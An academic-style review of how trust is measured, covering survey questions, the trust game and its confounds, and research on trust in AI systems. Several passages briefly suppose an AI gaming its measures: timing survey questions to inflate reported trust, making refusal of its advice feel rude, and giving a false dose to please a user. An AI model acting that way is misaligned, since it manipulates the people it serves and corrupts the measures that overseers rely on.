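The best-known survey question asks whether, "generally speaking", most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people", and respondents choose one of the two answers. The General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey use nearly the same wording, so researchers can compare countries and decades. *Measuring Trust* (Naef and Schupp, 2009) interprets the question as asking how trustworthy the respondent expects others to be. On that reading, the answer records a belief, and researchers have to infer from it whether the respondent would make herself vulnerable. The question also names no particular trustee, so it comes closest to measuring propensity in Mayer and colleagues' model, which is the general readiness to trust.

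One fault is that a person can agree with both answers. Suppose a woman thinks nearly everyone in her town is honest but still locks her bicycle, because it takes only one thief to steal it. She agrees with both answers but has to pick one. Most people may agree with both. In one group that Naef and Schupp surveyed in Germany, 73 per cent agreed that in general you can trust people, and 89 per cent agreed that it is better to be cautious before trusting strangers, so at least 62 per cent must have agreed with both.

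A question that mixes trust with caution can reverse a comparison between countries. Miller and Mitamura (2003) found that Japanese students scored as more trusting than American students on the standard question. When trust and caution were measured separately, the Americans scored higher on both.

The question also doesn't specify who "most people" are. A respondent who pictures her neighbours and colleagues may answer differently from one who pictures strangers in a railway station, even if both would treat any given person the same way. Replacing "most people" with the name of an AI system would remove this ambiguity, but respondents would still have to choose between trust and caution.

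### Reliability and validity

The remaining fault is that there is only one question. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when the thing it measures has not changed, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A hospital that tested surgeons' grip strength every morning might get almost the same readings each time. The readings would be reliable but not a valid measure of surgical skill.

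Psychologists often treat a person's score as her true level plus an error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If the errors are random, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a very unreliable measure cannot be very valid.

A respondent may misread a single question, or answer it just after hearing about a burglary. If she answers several questions, some of these errors cancel out. Researchers commonly measure the reliability of the combined answers with Cronbach's alpha, which is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* questions whose answers correlate at *r* on average. If *r* is 0.33, one question has a reliability of 0.33 and four together have 0.66.

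Naef and Schupp obtained an alpha of 0.66 for their own index of four questions. Two are statements about people in general, that you can trust them and that nowadays you can't rely on anybody. The other two mention strangers. One asks how much the respondent trusts strangers on first meeting them, and the other is the statement about being cautious with them. Respondents answer each question on a four-point scale.

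To check what the index measures, Naef and Schupp analysed 3,180 people's answers to its four questions and to others about trust in institutions, family, friends and neighbours. They found three groups of answers, which they interpreted as trust in institutions, in strangers and in people one knows. All four index questions belonged to the group about strangers. The two that don't mention strangers were also weakly linked to trust in people one knows, which suggests that some respondents think of friends when asked about "people".

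The index handles the ambiguity of "people" better than it handles caution. Naef and Schupp asked about trust and caution separately, but then averaged the answers, counting caution as a lack of trust. The woman with the locked bicycle would therefore get a middling score, as would someone with lukewarm views on everything.

The index is also not very stable. When 193 people answered again six weeks later, their two scores correlated at only 0.48. About a third had the same score, 37 per cent had a higher one and 30 per cent a lower one. In the abstract, Naef and Schupp call this reliability over time high, which is hard to reconcile with the figure. In the text, they explain that trust itself is only moderately stable, and they prefer another test of reliability, which gave 0.81. They may be right, but with only two measurements we cannot tell whether people changed their minds or the questionnaire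 produces noisy answers.

They also found two smaller distortions. People who were keen to make a good impression reported slightly more trust (a correlation of 0.11), as did respondents who reached the questions late in a long survey rather than early. An AI that chose when to ask people about their trust could raise the reported level by asking late in a long survey, without changing what anybody thought of it.

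Answers to different questions about general trust do not agree closely either. *Trusting the Trust Game* (Banerjee, Galizzi and Hortala-Vallve, 2021) used data from a representative sample of 1,052 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents answered the generalised trust question on an 11-point scale and a simpler question, about how much they trust most people, on a similar scale. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.58, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Respondents also answered a question about whether a stranger who found their lost wallet would return it with its contents. Those answers correlated with answers to the generalised question at 0.36, although general trust ought to matter in just that kind of situation.

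### The trust game

In the trust game, a player shows trust by giving up money. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced it as the investment game. Two strangers each start with $10. The sender decides how much of her money to send to the receiver, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver then decides how much to return, and the game ends.

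Suppose the sender sends $5. The receiver gets $15, now has $25, and returns $7. The sender ends up with $12 and the receiver with $18, so both have gained. In general, if the sender sends *T* and the receiver returns *Y*, the sender ends with 10 − *T* + *Y* and the receiver with 10 + 3*T* − *Y*.

If both players care only about their own money, the receiver returns nothing, because he moves last and each dollar he returns leaves him a dollar poorer. The sender can foresee that *Y* will be zero, which leaves her with 10 − *T*, so she does best by sending nothing. Each ends with $10, although they could have had $40 between them if she had sent everything.

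Berg and colleagues removed the usual selfish reasons for cooperating. The players played only once and had no contract or means of punishment, and neither the other player nor the experimenters could find out who had made which decision. Even so, 30 of the 32 senders sent money. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) reports averages of $5.16 sent and $4.66 returned, so senders lost 50 cents on average.

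Individual results varied widely around these averages. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, five senders sent all $10. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. Berg and colleagues then ran the game with a new group, who first saw a report of these decisions. The new senders sent about as much as before ($5.36 on average), but receivers returned more ($6.46), so the average sender now made a profit.

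*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pools 162 replications of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. Its results indicate that senders send less when their partner is simulated, when experimenters pay only a random subset of players, and when the game takes place in Africa. Complete anonymity made no significant difference. Averages vary a good deal between studies. *Verified Trust* (Brülhart and Usunier, 2008) reviews studies in which American senders sent 52 per cent of their money, French students 42 per cent and Germans 66 per cent. In an Israeli study, senders sent 76 per cent to partners of Ashkenazi origin and 40 per cent to partners of Sephardi origin. The senders had no evidence of how either group would behave, so the game was measuring their stereotypes.

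A version of the trust game in Naef and Schupp's German surveys gave similar results when they varied the stakes and the number of amounts players could choose from. But students sent more than other people, and most trust games use students. Among people who had not taken part in such surveys before, more trusting people were also more likely to agree to play.

*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006) notes that in many replications of the trust game, receivers have returned so little that senders lost money on average. Senders may be too optimistic about strangers, or they may have reasons for sending money other than expecting to be repaid.

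### Generosity

Senders in a trust game may give money out of generosity rather than trust. Generosity is cheap because the receiver gets three dollars for every dollar the sender gives up. Cox separated the two motives by running three versions of the game with different groups of students at the University of Arizona.

In the first version, 32 pairs played the ordinary trust game. In the second, 30 pairs played with the same money and tripling, but the receiver could not return anything. A sender who gives money in this version can't be relying on the receiver to repay her. Cox therefore counted as trust only the difference between the average amounts sent in the two versions. For example, if senders gave an average of $6 in the ordinary game and $4 in the second version, he would attribute $2 to trust.

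Senders gave less when nothing could come back, so trust played some part, though perhaps a small one. Brülhart and Usunier report that over several runs of Cox's design, people with no prospect of repayment gave between 61 and 97 per cent of what people sent in the ordinary game. Ashraf et al. had the same students in Russia, South Africa and the United States play both versions. The students sent 45 per cent of their money in the trust game and 25 per cent when nothing could come back.

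In Cox's third version, receivers got the same sums as in the ordinary game, and their partners had correspondingly less, but no sender had chosen to give them anything. If receivers return more in the ordinary game than in this version, they are repaying a kindness as well as sharing. Cox found such a difference. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated his experiment online with a non-university sample in the United States and replicated his result about senders, but not this one. The money receivers return may therefore measure a habit of sharing more than a response to being trusted, though a sender is just as safe with a receiver who shares out of habit.

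Brülhart and Usunier doubted that one can measure trust by subtracting what people give when the receiver cannot repay them from what they send in the trust game. When the only alternative to keeping the money is giving it away, people may give because they think the experimenter expects it. Brülhart and Usunier instead kept the ordinary trust game and gave some receivers more starting money than others. A sender who wants to help should send more to a poor receiver than to a rich one. The students in their experiment did not send significantly more to poor receivers, but they sent more when they expected a larger share back. Brülhart and Usunier concluded that trust was the main motive and generosity at most a minor one.

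Brülhart and Usunier's test only detects generosity that depends on how much the other person has. Some people enjoy giving no matter who benefits, and Brülhart and Usunier treated this "warm glow" as random variation. A sender motivated by it would give as much to the rich as to the poor, so their result is compatible with a fair amount of the giving that Cox found.

In the British sample, people who sent more in the trust game also tended to give more when they could simply share £10 with someone, but the correlation was only 0.27. Generosity therefore explains little of why some people send more than others. It could still raise the amount that nearly everybody sends, as Cox's averages suggest.

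### Attitude to risk

Sending money to a stranger is also a gamble, so a bold person might send more than a timid one even if both trust the stranger equally. *Distinguishing trust from risk* (Houser, Schunk and Winter, 2010) tested this with 204 senders at the University of Mannheim. Some played with a human receiver. For others, a computer set the return based on what receivers had returned in the experiment by Berg and colleagues.

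Houser and colleagues tried to keep the human and computer games alike. Senders who faced the computer saw how often each return occurred, so one group with human partners also saw past returns. In one version of the computer game, a person who made no decisions received whatever the computer did not return. Generous senders could therefore still benefit someone, but the average investment was 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.2 when no one else was involved. This is further evidence against generosity as the main motive.

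Each sender also chose between a safe and a risky lottery ten times. The safe one paid €2.00 or €1.60, and the risky one €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the risky lottery at the fifth choice, where it pays about €1.98 on average and the safe one pays €1.80. Switching earlier indicates a taste for risk, and switching later indicates a dislike of it.

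When a computer decided how much to return, senders' investments were related to their attitude to risk. In the two computer versions, 90 and 100 per cent of risk-seeking senders invested at least 4 of their 10 units, compared with 63 and 57 per cent of risk-averse senders. Houser and colleagues found no systematic relationship when the receivers were human, and concluded that trusting a person is not closely tied to willingness to take risks.

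This conclusion needs some caution because the simple correlations between risk attitude and investment were close to zero in every version, and the pattern with the computer appeared only after Houser and colleagues sorted senders into three types. Some groups were tiny, including one of six people. Risk-seeking senders also invested somewhat more than risk-averse ones in both human versions (4.7 against 3.6, and 6.1 against 5.6), though these differences could easily be due to chance. Houser and colleagues did not directly test whether risk attitude mattered less with people than with computers. The experiment makes it unlikely that the trust game measures only willingness to take risks, but that willingness may still have a modest effect on how much people invest.

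### Dislike of betrayal

A sender who loses her money to a dishonest partner may mind more than if she had lost it at roulette. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) looked for this difference. *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes the payoffs. The sender could keep $10 or give it to the other person, who then had $30 to divide. That person could split it equally, $15 each, or keep $22 and leave the sender with $8.

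Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants for the lowest probability of meeting a fair partner at which they would take the risk. Another group answered the same question about a gamble with identical payoffs in which chance decided the outcome. Because participants stated the odds they required rather than the odds they expected, a low opinion of strangers should not in itself affect their answers. Someone who only cared about her average payoff would require a probability *p* such that 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10, which is 2/7, or about 29 per cent, in both cases.

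Bohnet and Zeckhauser reported that participants demanded better odds when a person decided the outcome than when chance did. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, participants usually required a 30 to 40 per cent chance of a good outcome when chance decided, and 10 to 20 percentage points more when a person did in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found that people generally demanded better odds from a person in those three countries and in China, Oman and Turkey. These results fit Baier's view that a lottery can disappoint us but only someone we trust can betray us.

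Whether this dislike of betrayal distorts the measurement depends on how trust is defined. A player may think her partner is probably honest but send less money because she can't bear the thought of being cheated. If trust is an expectation, she trusts him, and the amount she sends understates her trust. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, her dread means that she trusts him less, and the lower amount is accurate. Under the first definition, generosity causes the opposite error by raising the amount sent, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

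### A felt duty to show trust

In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer (2025) argue that people often trust because they think they ought to. In the basic version of their game, a participant can keep $5 or give it to a stranger, for whom it becomes $20. The stranger then returns $10 or keeps everything.

In two early studies, participants put the chance of getting money back from a stranger at 45 and 59 per cent on average. They said they would need a 62 or 75 per cent chance of winning before they would risk $5 to win $10 in a lottery. Comparing each participant's two answers, Dunning and colleagues calculated that only 30 per cent should have given their money to the stranger, but 64 per cent did so in one study and 56 per cent in the other. Most of those who gave came out ahead, because 79 and 90 per cent of the strangers returned the money.

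These figures depend on people knowing what odds they would accept. A participant who expects to be repaid 59 per cent of the time would gain on average by giving, so her choice looks unreasonable only when compared with what she said about lotteries. A stronger test compares people's choices in two situations. Dunning and colleagues told some participants that the stranger would have to decide by flipping a coin. The coin slightly improved the odds of repayment, but the share who gave their money fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Participants also thought it less rude to keep their money when a coin would decide. Dunning and colleagues infer that people give partly to avoid suggesting that the stranger is dishonest, which is not a concern when a coin decides.

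The participants' feelings are consistent with this. People who gave typically expected to feel tense or guilty if they did not. This expected discomfort accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in participants' choices, more than how likely they thought repayment was (9 per cent) or how pleasant they thought giving would feel (6 per cent). Most of the variation remains unexplained. Of those who gave, 41 per cent said they did not want to or were ambivalent. Dunning and colleagues regard this discomfort as a sign that people feel bound by a norm, and do not claim that the discomfort causes them to give.

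Describing the same choice differently also changed how participants behaved. In two studies with 121 and 97 students, Dunning and colleagues gave the trust game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma the same payoffs. In the trust game, the partner responded to the student's decision, while in the prisoner's dilemma both chose at the same time. In the trust game, 63 per cent of students took the risk in the first study and 56 per cent in the second, compared with 31 and 36 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Students were somewhat more optimistic about their partners in the trust game, but Dunning and colleagues say this explains only part of the difference. A separate group thought the trust game resembled doing a favour, while the prisoner's dilemma reminded them more of poker.

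Dunning's participants took more risks with people than with lotteries, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser's took fewer. This may be because they made their choices in different ways. Participants who name the odds they require are setting a policy for partners in general, so a high requirement insults no particular person. Participants who must say yes or no to one stranger may feel that refusing is a judgement on him. No experiment described here tests this explanation, and the payoffs also differed. Dunning's participants could lose everything they had handed over, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser's would still have kept $8 of their $10.

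If Dunning and colleagues are right, some people who hand over money do not expect the receiver to treat them well, so by most definitions they do not trust him. The same politeness can affect how people respond to advice. Dunning and colleagues cite research by Sah and co-authors (2019) on financial advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. Disclosure, which should make the advice easier for clients to turn down, can make it harder, because a refusal then implies that the adviser is acting on the conflict. An AI rewarded whenever people followed its advice could similarly earn more reward by making them feel that refusing would be rude.

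## Why survey answers and observed behaviour disagree

Some studies have found no relationship between people's answers to the generalised trust question and how much money they send in the trust game, and others have found a weak one. If both measured trust, people who say that most people can be trusted should send more than people who say that you can't be too careful. In one well-known experiment, survey answers predicted how much people returned to a sender better than how much they sent.

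### The Harvard experiment

In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) gave a long survey to 258 Harvard undergraduates, and 196 of them played a game for money three to four weeks later. The partners in each pair met, counted the acquaintances they shared, and then separated. The sender got $15 and could send any part of it. The experimenters doubled that amount, and the receiver decided how much to return. Half of the receivers could first promise to return at least as much as the sender sent.

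Students who thought most people can be trusted sent their partners only 22 cents more than other students did, and the average amount sent was $12.41. Glaeser and colleagues tried twelve measures of trusting attitudes, including two long psychological questionnaires, and ten had no significant relationship with the amount sent. The two exceptions were both about strangers. For example, students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. With twelve measures, one or two could look significant by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because these two predicted behaviour only when the partners were strangers.

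Reports of past behaviour also predicted how much students sent. The survey asked how often they lent money to friends, lent them possessions, and left their door unlocked when nobody was in. An index of these answers had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent. It had a correlation of 0.15 with the price students put, in a second experiment, on an envelope that contained $10 and had their address on it. An assistant would drop the envelope in a public place, so a student who expected a passer-by to post it should have valued it highly.

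The general attitude questions predicted what receivers did better. An index of three questions, about whether most people can be trusted, are fair and are helpful, correlated at 0.34 with the money a student returned. Students' reports of their own trustworthiness did not predict how much they returned. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the best way to find out whether someone is trustworthy is to ask whether he trusts others.

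The result about senders is imprecise. Most of them (71 per cent) sent all $15, which left little variation for any survey to predict. The 22-cent difference has a standard error of $1.02, so the data are compatible with trusting students sending anywhere from $1.80 less to $2.20 more than other students. Glaeser and colleagues said they could not rule out a small positive relationship.

### Larger and more varied samples

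*A nationwide laboratory* (Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2003) ran a trust game with a large sample of German households. Both players started with 10 euros, and the experimenters doubled whatever either sent. *Understanding Trust* (Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, 2013) reports that survey measures of trust correlated with how much people sent but not with how much they returned, the opposite of the Harvard results. However, these measures were not the generalised trust question. *On representative social capital* (Bellemare and Kröger, 2007) found the same pattern among Dutch households.

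Naef and Schupp used the game that Fehr and colleagues had designed, and Schupp worked on both studies, so the two studies are not fully independent. Among about 1,660 people, the index of trust in strangers correlated with the amount sent at 0.12. Trust in institutions and trust in family, friends and neighbours had no measurable relationship with the amount sent. The Harvard questions about past behaviour correlated with it slightly more strongly than the index did, at 0.16. Naef and Schupp did not compare the generalised trust question with play in the game, so their study does not directly contradict the Harvard result.

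In *Measuring people's trust*, Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues (2009) did ask the generalised question, in a British sample that leaned towards older and lower-income people. Interviewers visited people at home and gave them £10, which they could keep or give to a stranger, who would receive £40. The stranger could then return £22 or keep everything. Half of the participants got £12 instead and kept the extra £2 whatever they decided. The researchers made the choice all-or-nothing because they thought that letting people send any amount encourages gifts and small gambles.

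Of the 170 people who made this choice, 43 per cent gave the stranger the money, and half of the strangers repaid it. The survey question did not predict who would give. Among those who said most people can be trusted, 43.1 per cent gave, compared with 42.7 per cent of those who said you can't be too careful. But only 161 people chose one of those two answers, so the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 16 percentage points in either direction. Strangers who said most people can be trusted repaid somewhat more often than those who gave the cautious answer (55 versus 44 per cent). The Harvard receivers showed the same pattern, but the difference in Britain could easily be due to chance.

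In *Measuring trust: A reinvestigation*, Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018) repeated the Harvard experiment with the same protocol and got the same result. When they replaced the Harvard game with the original one by Berg and colleagues, in which both players start with money, survey answers correlated significantly with the amount sent. They took this to suggest that trust is a single construct that either method can measure. A significant correlation shows that two measures overlap, but not that they overlap much, so this is a strong conclusion to draw from it. Banerjee and colleagues (2021) also found a positive relationship between behaviour in the trust game and answers to the generalised question in their British sample.

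The largest comparison of individuals is by Carlin, Love and Smith (2017), in *Measures of Interpersonal Trust*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They pooled 2,375 senders from eight studies in seven countries and found a correlation of 0.11 between the generalised question and the amount sent. They also compared the average amount sent in 167 studies with the average survey answer in each study's country, and found a correlation of 0.22. When they averaged the studies within each of the 36 countries, the correlation rose to 0.29. They call this last correlation significant, though its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

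### How far the studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies about senders may come from sample size. The correlation between survey answers and sending was 0.11 in the OECD paper and 0.12 in Naef and Schupp's German data. A study needs about 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11. The Harvard study had fewer than 100 senders and the British one had 170, so both would probably have found no significant correlation even if one of that size existed.

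The more important puzzle is why the relationship is so weak. The correlation is 0.11, so survey answers account for about 1 per cent of the variation in how much people send.

Random error explains some of the disagreement. In a study by Carlin and colleagues, people's answers to the generalised question correlated over seven months at only 0.46 in Spain and 0.42 in Colombia. The amounts that Spanish participants sent in the game on two occasions correlated to a similar degree. Two measures this unreliable could not correlate at much more than 0.44 even if both measured the same thing. Carlin and colleagues corrected for the error in the survey question, which raised its correlation with the game from 0.11 to 0.17. Using their figures to correct for the error in the game as well raises it to about 0.25.

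A correlation of 0.25 still leaves about 94 per cent of the variation in one measure unrelated to the other. The correction also treats every change between the two occasions as error, so the true correlation is lower if some people's trust really changed in those months. Most of the disagreement between surveys and trust games therefore needs another explanation.

Behavioural measures can also disagree with each other. At Harvard, the correlation between the amount a student sent and the value she put on the dropped envelope was only 0.16. A designer who ignored surveys and rewarded an AI for trusting behaviour would still have to choose which behaviour to count.

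### Different questions

One explanation is that the generalised question doesn't specify who "most people" are, whereas the other player in a trust game is usually a stranger. The evidence for this is fairly good, since questions about strangers predicted how much players sent both at Harvard and in Germany, while questions about parliament or neighbours did not. This also removes much of the conflict between the American and German results, because Fehr and colleagues had not used the question that failed to predict behaviour at Harvard.

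In Spain, Carlin and colleagues compared two versions of the survey question and the game. When both were about an anonymous person, the correlation between survey answers and amounts sent was 0.05. When participants learned which region the person came from or which party they supported, the average correlation was 0.40. For example, a participant might have to say whether someone from Madrid can be trusted, and decide how much to send to someone from Madrid.

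Carlin and colleagues think the labels made participants picture the same sort of person when answering the survey and when playing the game. The labels may also have introduced prejudice into both measures. A participant who dislikes Catalans could give a suspicious answer about them and also send them less money, which would make the two measures agree. Even so, the result suggests that a survey predicts behaviour better when it asks about the particular trustee. If that holds for AI, asking people whether they trust AI in general would be a poor way to predict whether they will let a particular system manage their savings.

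### Different samples

Sapienza and colleagues suggested that the type of sample matters. Students who answer a survey at their university may picture other students when they read "most people", whereas German householders have to think about a much more varied population. But there is no consistent difference between students and other people in the individual studies that Carlin and colleagues pooled:

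| Sample | Senders | Correlation between survey answer and amount sent |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Mexico | 163 | 0.30 |
| Students, El Salvador | 147 | 0.18 |
| Students, Uruguay | 231 | 0.17 |
| Students, Chile | 287 | 0.15 |
| Adults, United States | 461 | 0.10 |
| Students, South Africa | 308 | 0.07 |
| Students, United States | 158 | 0.05 |
| National sample, Spain | 620 | 0.05 |

Some of these differences are probably chance, but the table gives no reason to think that student samples weaken the relationship. Ermisch and colleagues found no relationship in a sample of ordinary households either.

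Whether a study compares countries or individuals seems to matter more. In a single experiment, everyone faces the same pool of strangers, so differences in how much people send depend on the senders. Between countries, the strangers may also differ in trustworthiness, which should affect both what people say about others and how much they send them. Averaging also cancels out some of the random error in individual answers. Carlin and colleagues therefore expected survey answers and behaviour to correlate more strongly across countries than across individuals, and found that they did. Similarly, a survey might track how trust in an AI differed between countries but poorly predict which users would rely on it.

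### Changes to the game

Glaeser and colleagues listed three ways their game differed from the original. In their game, receivers could make promises, partners knew who they were playing with, and the experimenters doubled the money instead of tripling it. They left out a fourth difference, that only the sender started with money.

Whether the receiver starts with money matters if senders dislike inequality. Suppose a sender in the Harvard game expects nothing back. If she keeps her $15, the receiver has nothing. If she sends $5, it doubles and both have $10, so she can have a reason to send money without trusting the receiver. In the original game both players start with $10, so any transfer puts the receiver ahead unless he returns some of it. A sender who wants equality and expects nothing back should then send nothing.

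Sapienza and colleagues also gave money only to the sender, who had $50, and they tripled what she sent. A transfer of $12.50 left both players with $37.50 before the receiver returned anything. They asked each student how much a receiver would return for every possible transfer, and compared the answers with what that student sent. Expectations about transfers of $20 or more predicted how much students sent, but expectations about smaller transfers did not. They interpreted this as a sign that small transfers are closer to charity than to trust. Alternatively, a student deciding whether to risk $40 may have little reason to consider what would happen if she sent $5.

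The results of these studies fit this explanation quite well. Survey answers predicted sending in Germany, where both players started with money, and in the second experiment by Aksoy and colleagues. They did not predict sending at Harvard or in the British experiment, where the receiver had nothing unless the sender gave him something.

There are also reasons for doubt. Most Harvard senders sent three times as much as equality required. The students in Brülhart and Usunier's experiment did not send significantly more to poor receivers. The original game also triples the money and keeps partners anonymous, so restoring it may change more than who starts with money. Finally, the same weak relationship can produce both a significant and a non-significant correlation. To show that who starts with money matters, researchers would have to vary only that and compare the two correlations directly.

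### Answers based on the respondent's own conduct

None of this explains why the Harvard students who gave more trusting answers were also more trustworthy. Glaeser and colleagues suggested that students may have judged others by themselves. A student can't know how most people behave, so when asked whether they can be trusted, she may consider what she would do in their place. People tend to overestimate how similar others are to themselves, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. If students answered this way, a student who always repays her debts would say that most people can be trusted, and her answer would predict how much she returns as a receiver.

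Sapienza and colleagues tested this with 502 business students at the University of Chicago. Each student first played as a sender, then predicted how much a receiver would return for each possible transfer, and finally played as a receiver. Students could earn money for accurate predictions. Those who expected a dollar more from others returned about 60 cents more themselves, and expectations accounted for roughly a third of the variation in what students returned. This relationship is much stronger than any that studies found between the generalised question and sending.

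Projection may not be the explanation, because people's beliefs about others could also influence their own behaviour. Someone who believes that most people repay may feel obliged to repay too. Berg and colleagues found that receivers returned more after seeing a report of earlier games, which suggests that information about others can change how people behave. The Chicago students also made their predictions just before deciding what to return, so some may have wanted their decisions to match their predictions.

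In Germany, survey answers did not predict how much people returned. Sapienza and colleagues conjecture that people project their own behaviour onto others less when they know they are not typical of the population in question, but say this needs further testing. A business student among business students has more reason to think herself typical than a farmer in a national survey does.

### Beliefs mixed with preferences

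A sender's decision depends on her beliefs about the receiver and on preferences such as generosity, attitude to risk and dislike of betrayal. If the survey question measures mainly beliefs, it will predict sending only weakly, even if everyone answers honestly and accurately.

The Chicago data support this explanation. Students who said most people can be trusted sent about $2.50 more out of $50, and the difference was borderline significant. When Sapienza and colleagues controlled for how much students expected to get back, the difference fell to $1.59 and was no longer significant. Willingness to gamble, measured with lotteries, also predicted sending. Naef and Schupp found something similar in Germany. In a subgroup of 246 people, the index of trust in strangers correlated at 0.23 with how much senders expected to get back, about twice its correlation with how much people sent.

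In the British experiment, people's beliefs about whether the stranger would repay them mattered a great deal to what they did, but the general survey question captured little of those beliefs. Of the participants who put the chance of repayment below even, 23 per cent had given the stranger their money, compared with 69 per cent of those who put it at even. The two groups differed much less on the survey question, where 28 and 40 per cent said most people can be trusted. Most participants reported their beliefs, but only after deciding, so some may have been justifying their decision.

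Researchers disagree about whether survey answers mostly reflect beliefs. Fehr (2009), in *On the Economics and Biology of Trust*, argues that they also reflect preferences. In a national German survey, people gave less trusting answers if they disliked risk, said they would take revenge for a wrong, or never did voluntary work. Fehr used the revenge questions as an indirect measure of how much people dislike betrayal, reasoning that people who hate being cheated will want to punish cheats. In a trust game with more than 1,400 senders in Germany and the United States, these preferences did not predict how much senders expected to get back.

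The measure of revenge is questionable because someone who has often been cheated may have become both vengeful and pessimistic. The link with revenge would then reflect a belief learned from experience. The evidence about risk is stronger because it comes from several sources. The Chicago students who were more willing to gamble in a lottery also gave more trusting survey answers. Ermisch and colleagues found that 65 per cent of people who were willing to take risks in trusting strangers said most people can be trusted, compared with 28 per cent of the rest, although their question about risk is nearly a question about trust.

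Fehr gives practical advice similar to that of Sapienza and colleagues. A researcher who wants to know what people believe should describe a trust game to them and ask how much they expect the receiver to return. But Fehr and Sapienza's group disagree about whether that belief is trust. Sapienza and colleagues define trust as an expectation, while Fehr defines it as the act of putting resources at another person's disposal in the hope of benefiting.

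Fehr imagines two senders. One thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the receiver will repay her, and sends her money. The other puts the chance at 40 per cent and keeps hers. Only the first sender trusts the receiver by Fehr's definition, but the second trusts him more by a purely belief-based definition. No experiment can settle which definition is right, because people who disagree about it would still agree about what each sender thinks and does. A designer would have to choose a definition before deciding which sender an AI should get more reward for.

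### What disagreement means for measurement

Two measures of trust can disagree because at least one is bad, or because they measure different things. One way to look for a bad measure is to compare both with something that should be related to trust. Carlin and colleagues used national income per person, since economists expect trust to make trade easier. Across 163 studies, survey answers accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in income and trust games for 8 per cent. When they excluded studies of students, leaving 40, the figures were 20 and 26 per cent, so neither measure was consistently better.

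The wish to make a good impression may also distort survey answers. Naef and Schupp found that it had a slight effect on survey answers but no significant effect on the amount sent in the game, which Fehr counts in the game's favour. However, its correlation was 0.11 with survey answers and 0.08 with the amount sent, so the two measures may hardly differ in this respect.

The correlation between the generalised question and the trust game is about 0.25 after correcting for random error, which suggests that they mostly measure different things and that their average would have no clear meaning. Averaging makes sense if both methods measure the same thing and their errors are random and independent. In that case, two measures with a reliability of 0.44, about the level that Carlin and colleagues found, would have a combined reliability of about 0.61. A much noisier measure should count for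 less, and one that was consistently too high would make the average too high.

For example, a hospital might measure trust by averaging each patient's stated confidence in their surgeon with a record of whether they had the operation. A patient who trusts her surgeon but refuses the operation because she is terrified of the anaesthetic could then get the same middling score as a man who distrusts his surgeon but has the operation because there is no other surgeon on his island. The hospital couldn't tell from the score that she needs to talk to an anaesthetist and he needs a better surgeon.

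## Trust in AI systems: what people report, feel and do

Most research on trust in AI borrows its definitions and questionnaires from research on trust between people. A patient who asks a chatbot about her hip may think it is competent, feel that it cares and follow its advice. Researchers can measure all three much as they would if she had asked a surgeon. But a high score is harder to interpret if a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

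### Whether a machine can be trusted

On Baier's account, people can rely on a chatbot but cannot properly trust it, because it has no good will. Jones's account leads to the same conclusion, since a system without thoughts cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it.

One reply is that this argument is about what deserves trust, whereas a questionnaire measures the attitude people have. A patient can trust an impostor, and she can also trust a machine if she treats it as though it had good will. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reviews research in which people applied the social habits of human conversation to computers, for instance by warming to a computer that complimented them. If this reply is right, psychologists can study people's trust in machines, but that trust may always be misplaced.

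A more ambitious reply is that good will matters because it makes a trustee respond to the trustor's dependence. If a chatbot checked a drug dose more carefully whenever a user said she would take it without asking a doctor, she would get much of what a doctor's good will gives her. A defender of the objection can answer that the chatbot is not someone who can betray her. If it gave her a false dose to please her, she would complain to the company that built it. Some of what people call trust in a chatbot may therefore be trust in its makers, and answers to a question that mentions only the chatbot don't show which of the two people trust.

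Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, showed 801 participants AI-generated replies to personal dilemmas. They told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. On scales from 0 to 7, participants rated the supposed human 0.56 points higher for performance trust, which is belief in someone's capability, and 1.09 points higher for moral trust, which is belief in their integrity. The larger gap in moral trust may mean that people hesitate more over an AI's integrity than over its competence, though the confidence intervals overlap. The ratings do not show whether participants meant "integrity" literally when they applied it to an AI.

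### A questionnaire for trust in AI

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a questionnaire that measures cognitive and affective trust in AI separately. They collected 56 adjectives from five earlier accounts of trust, including McAllister's, then removed synonyms and gave each remaining adjective an opposite, which left 33 pairs such as "incompetent – competent" and "ignoring – caring". They expected 20 pairs to measure cognitive trust and 13 affective trust. Respondents mark a point between the two words in each pair, which avoids the bias that arises when people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire.

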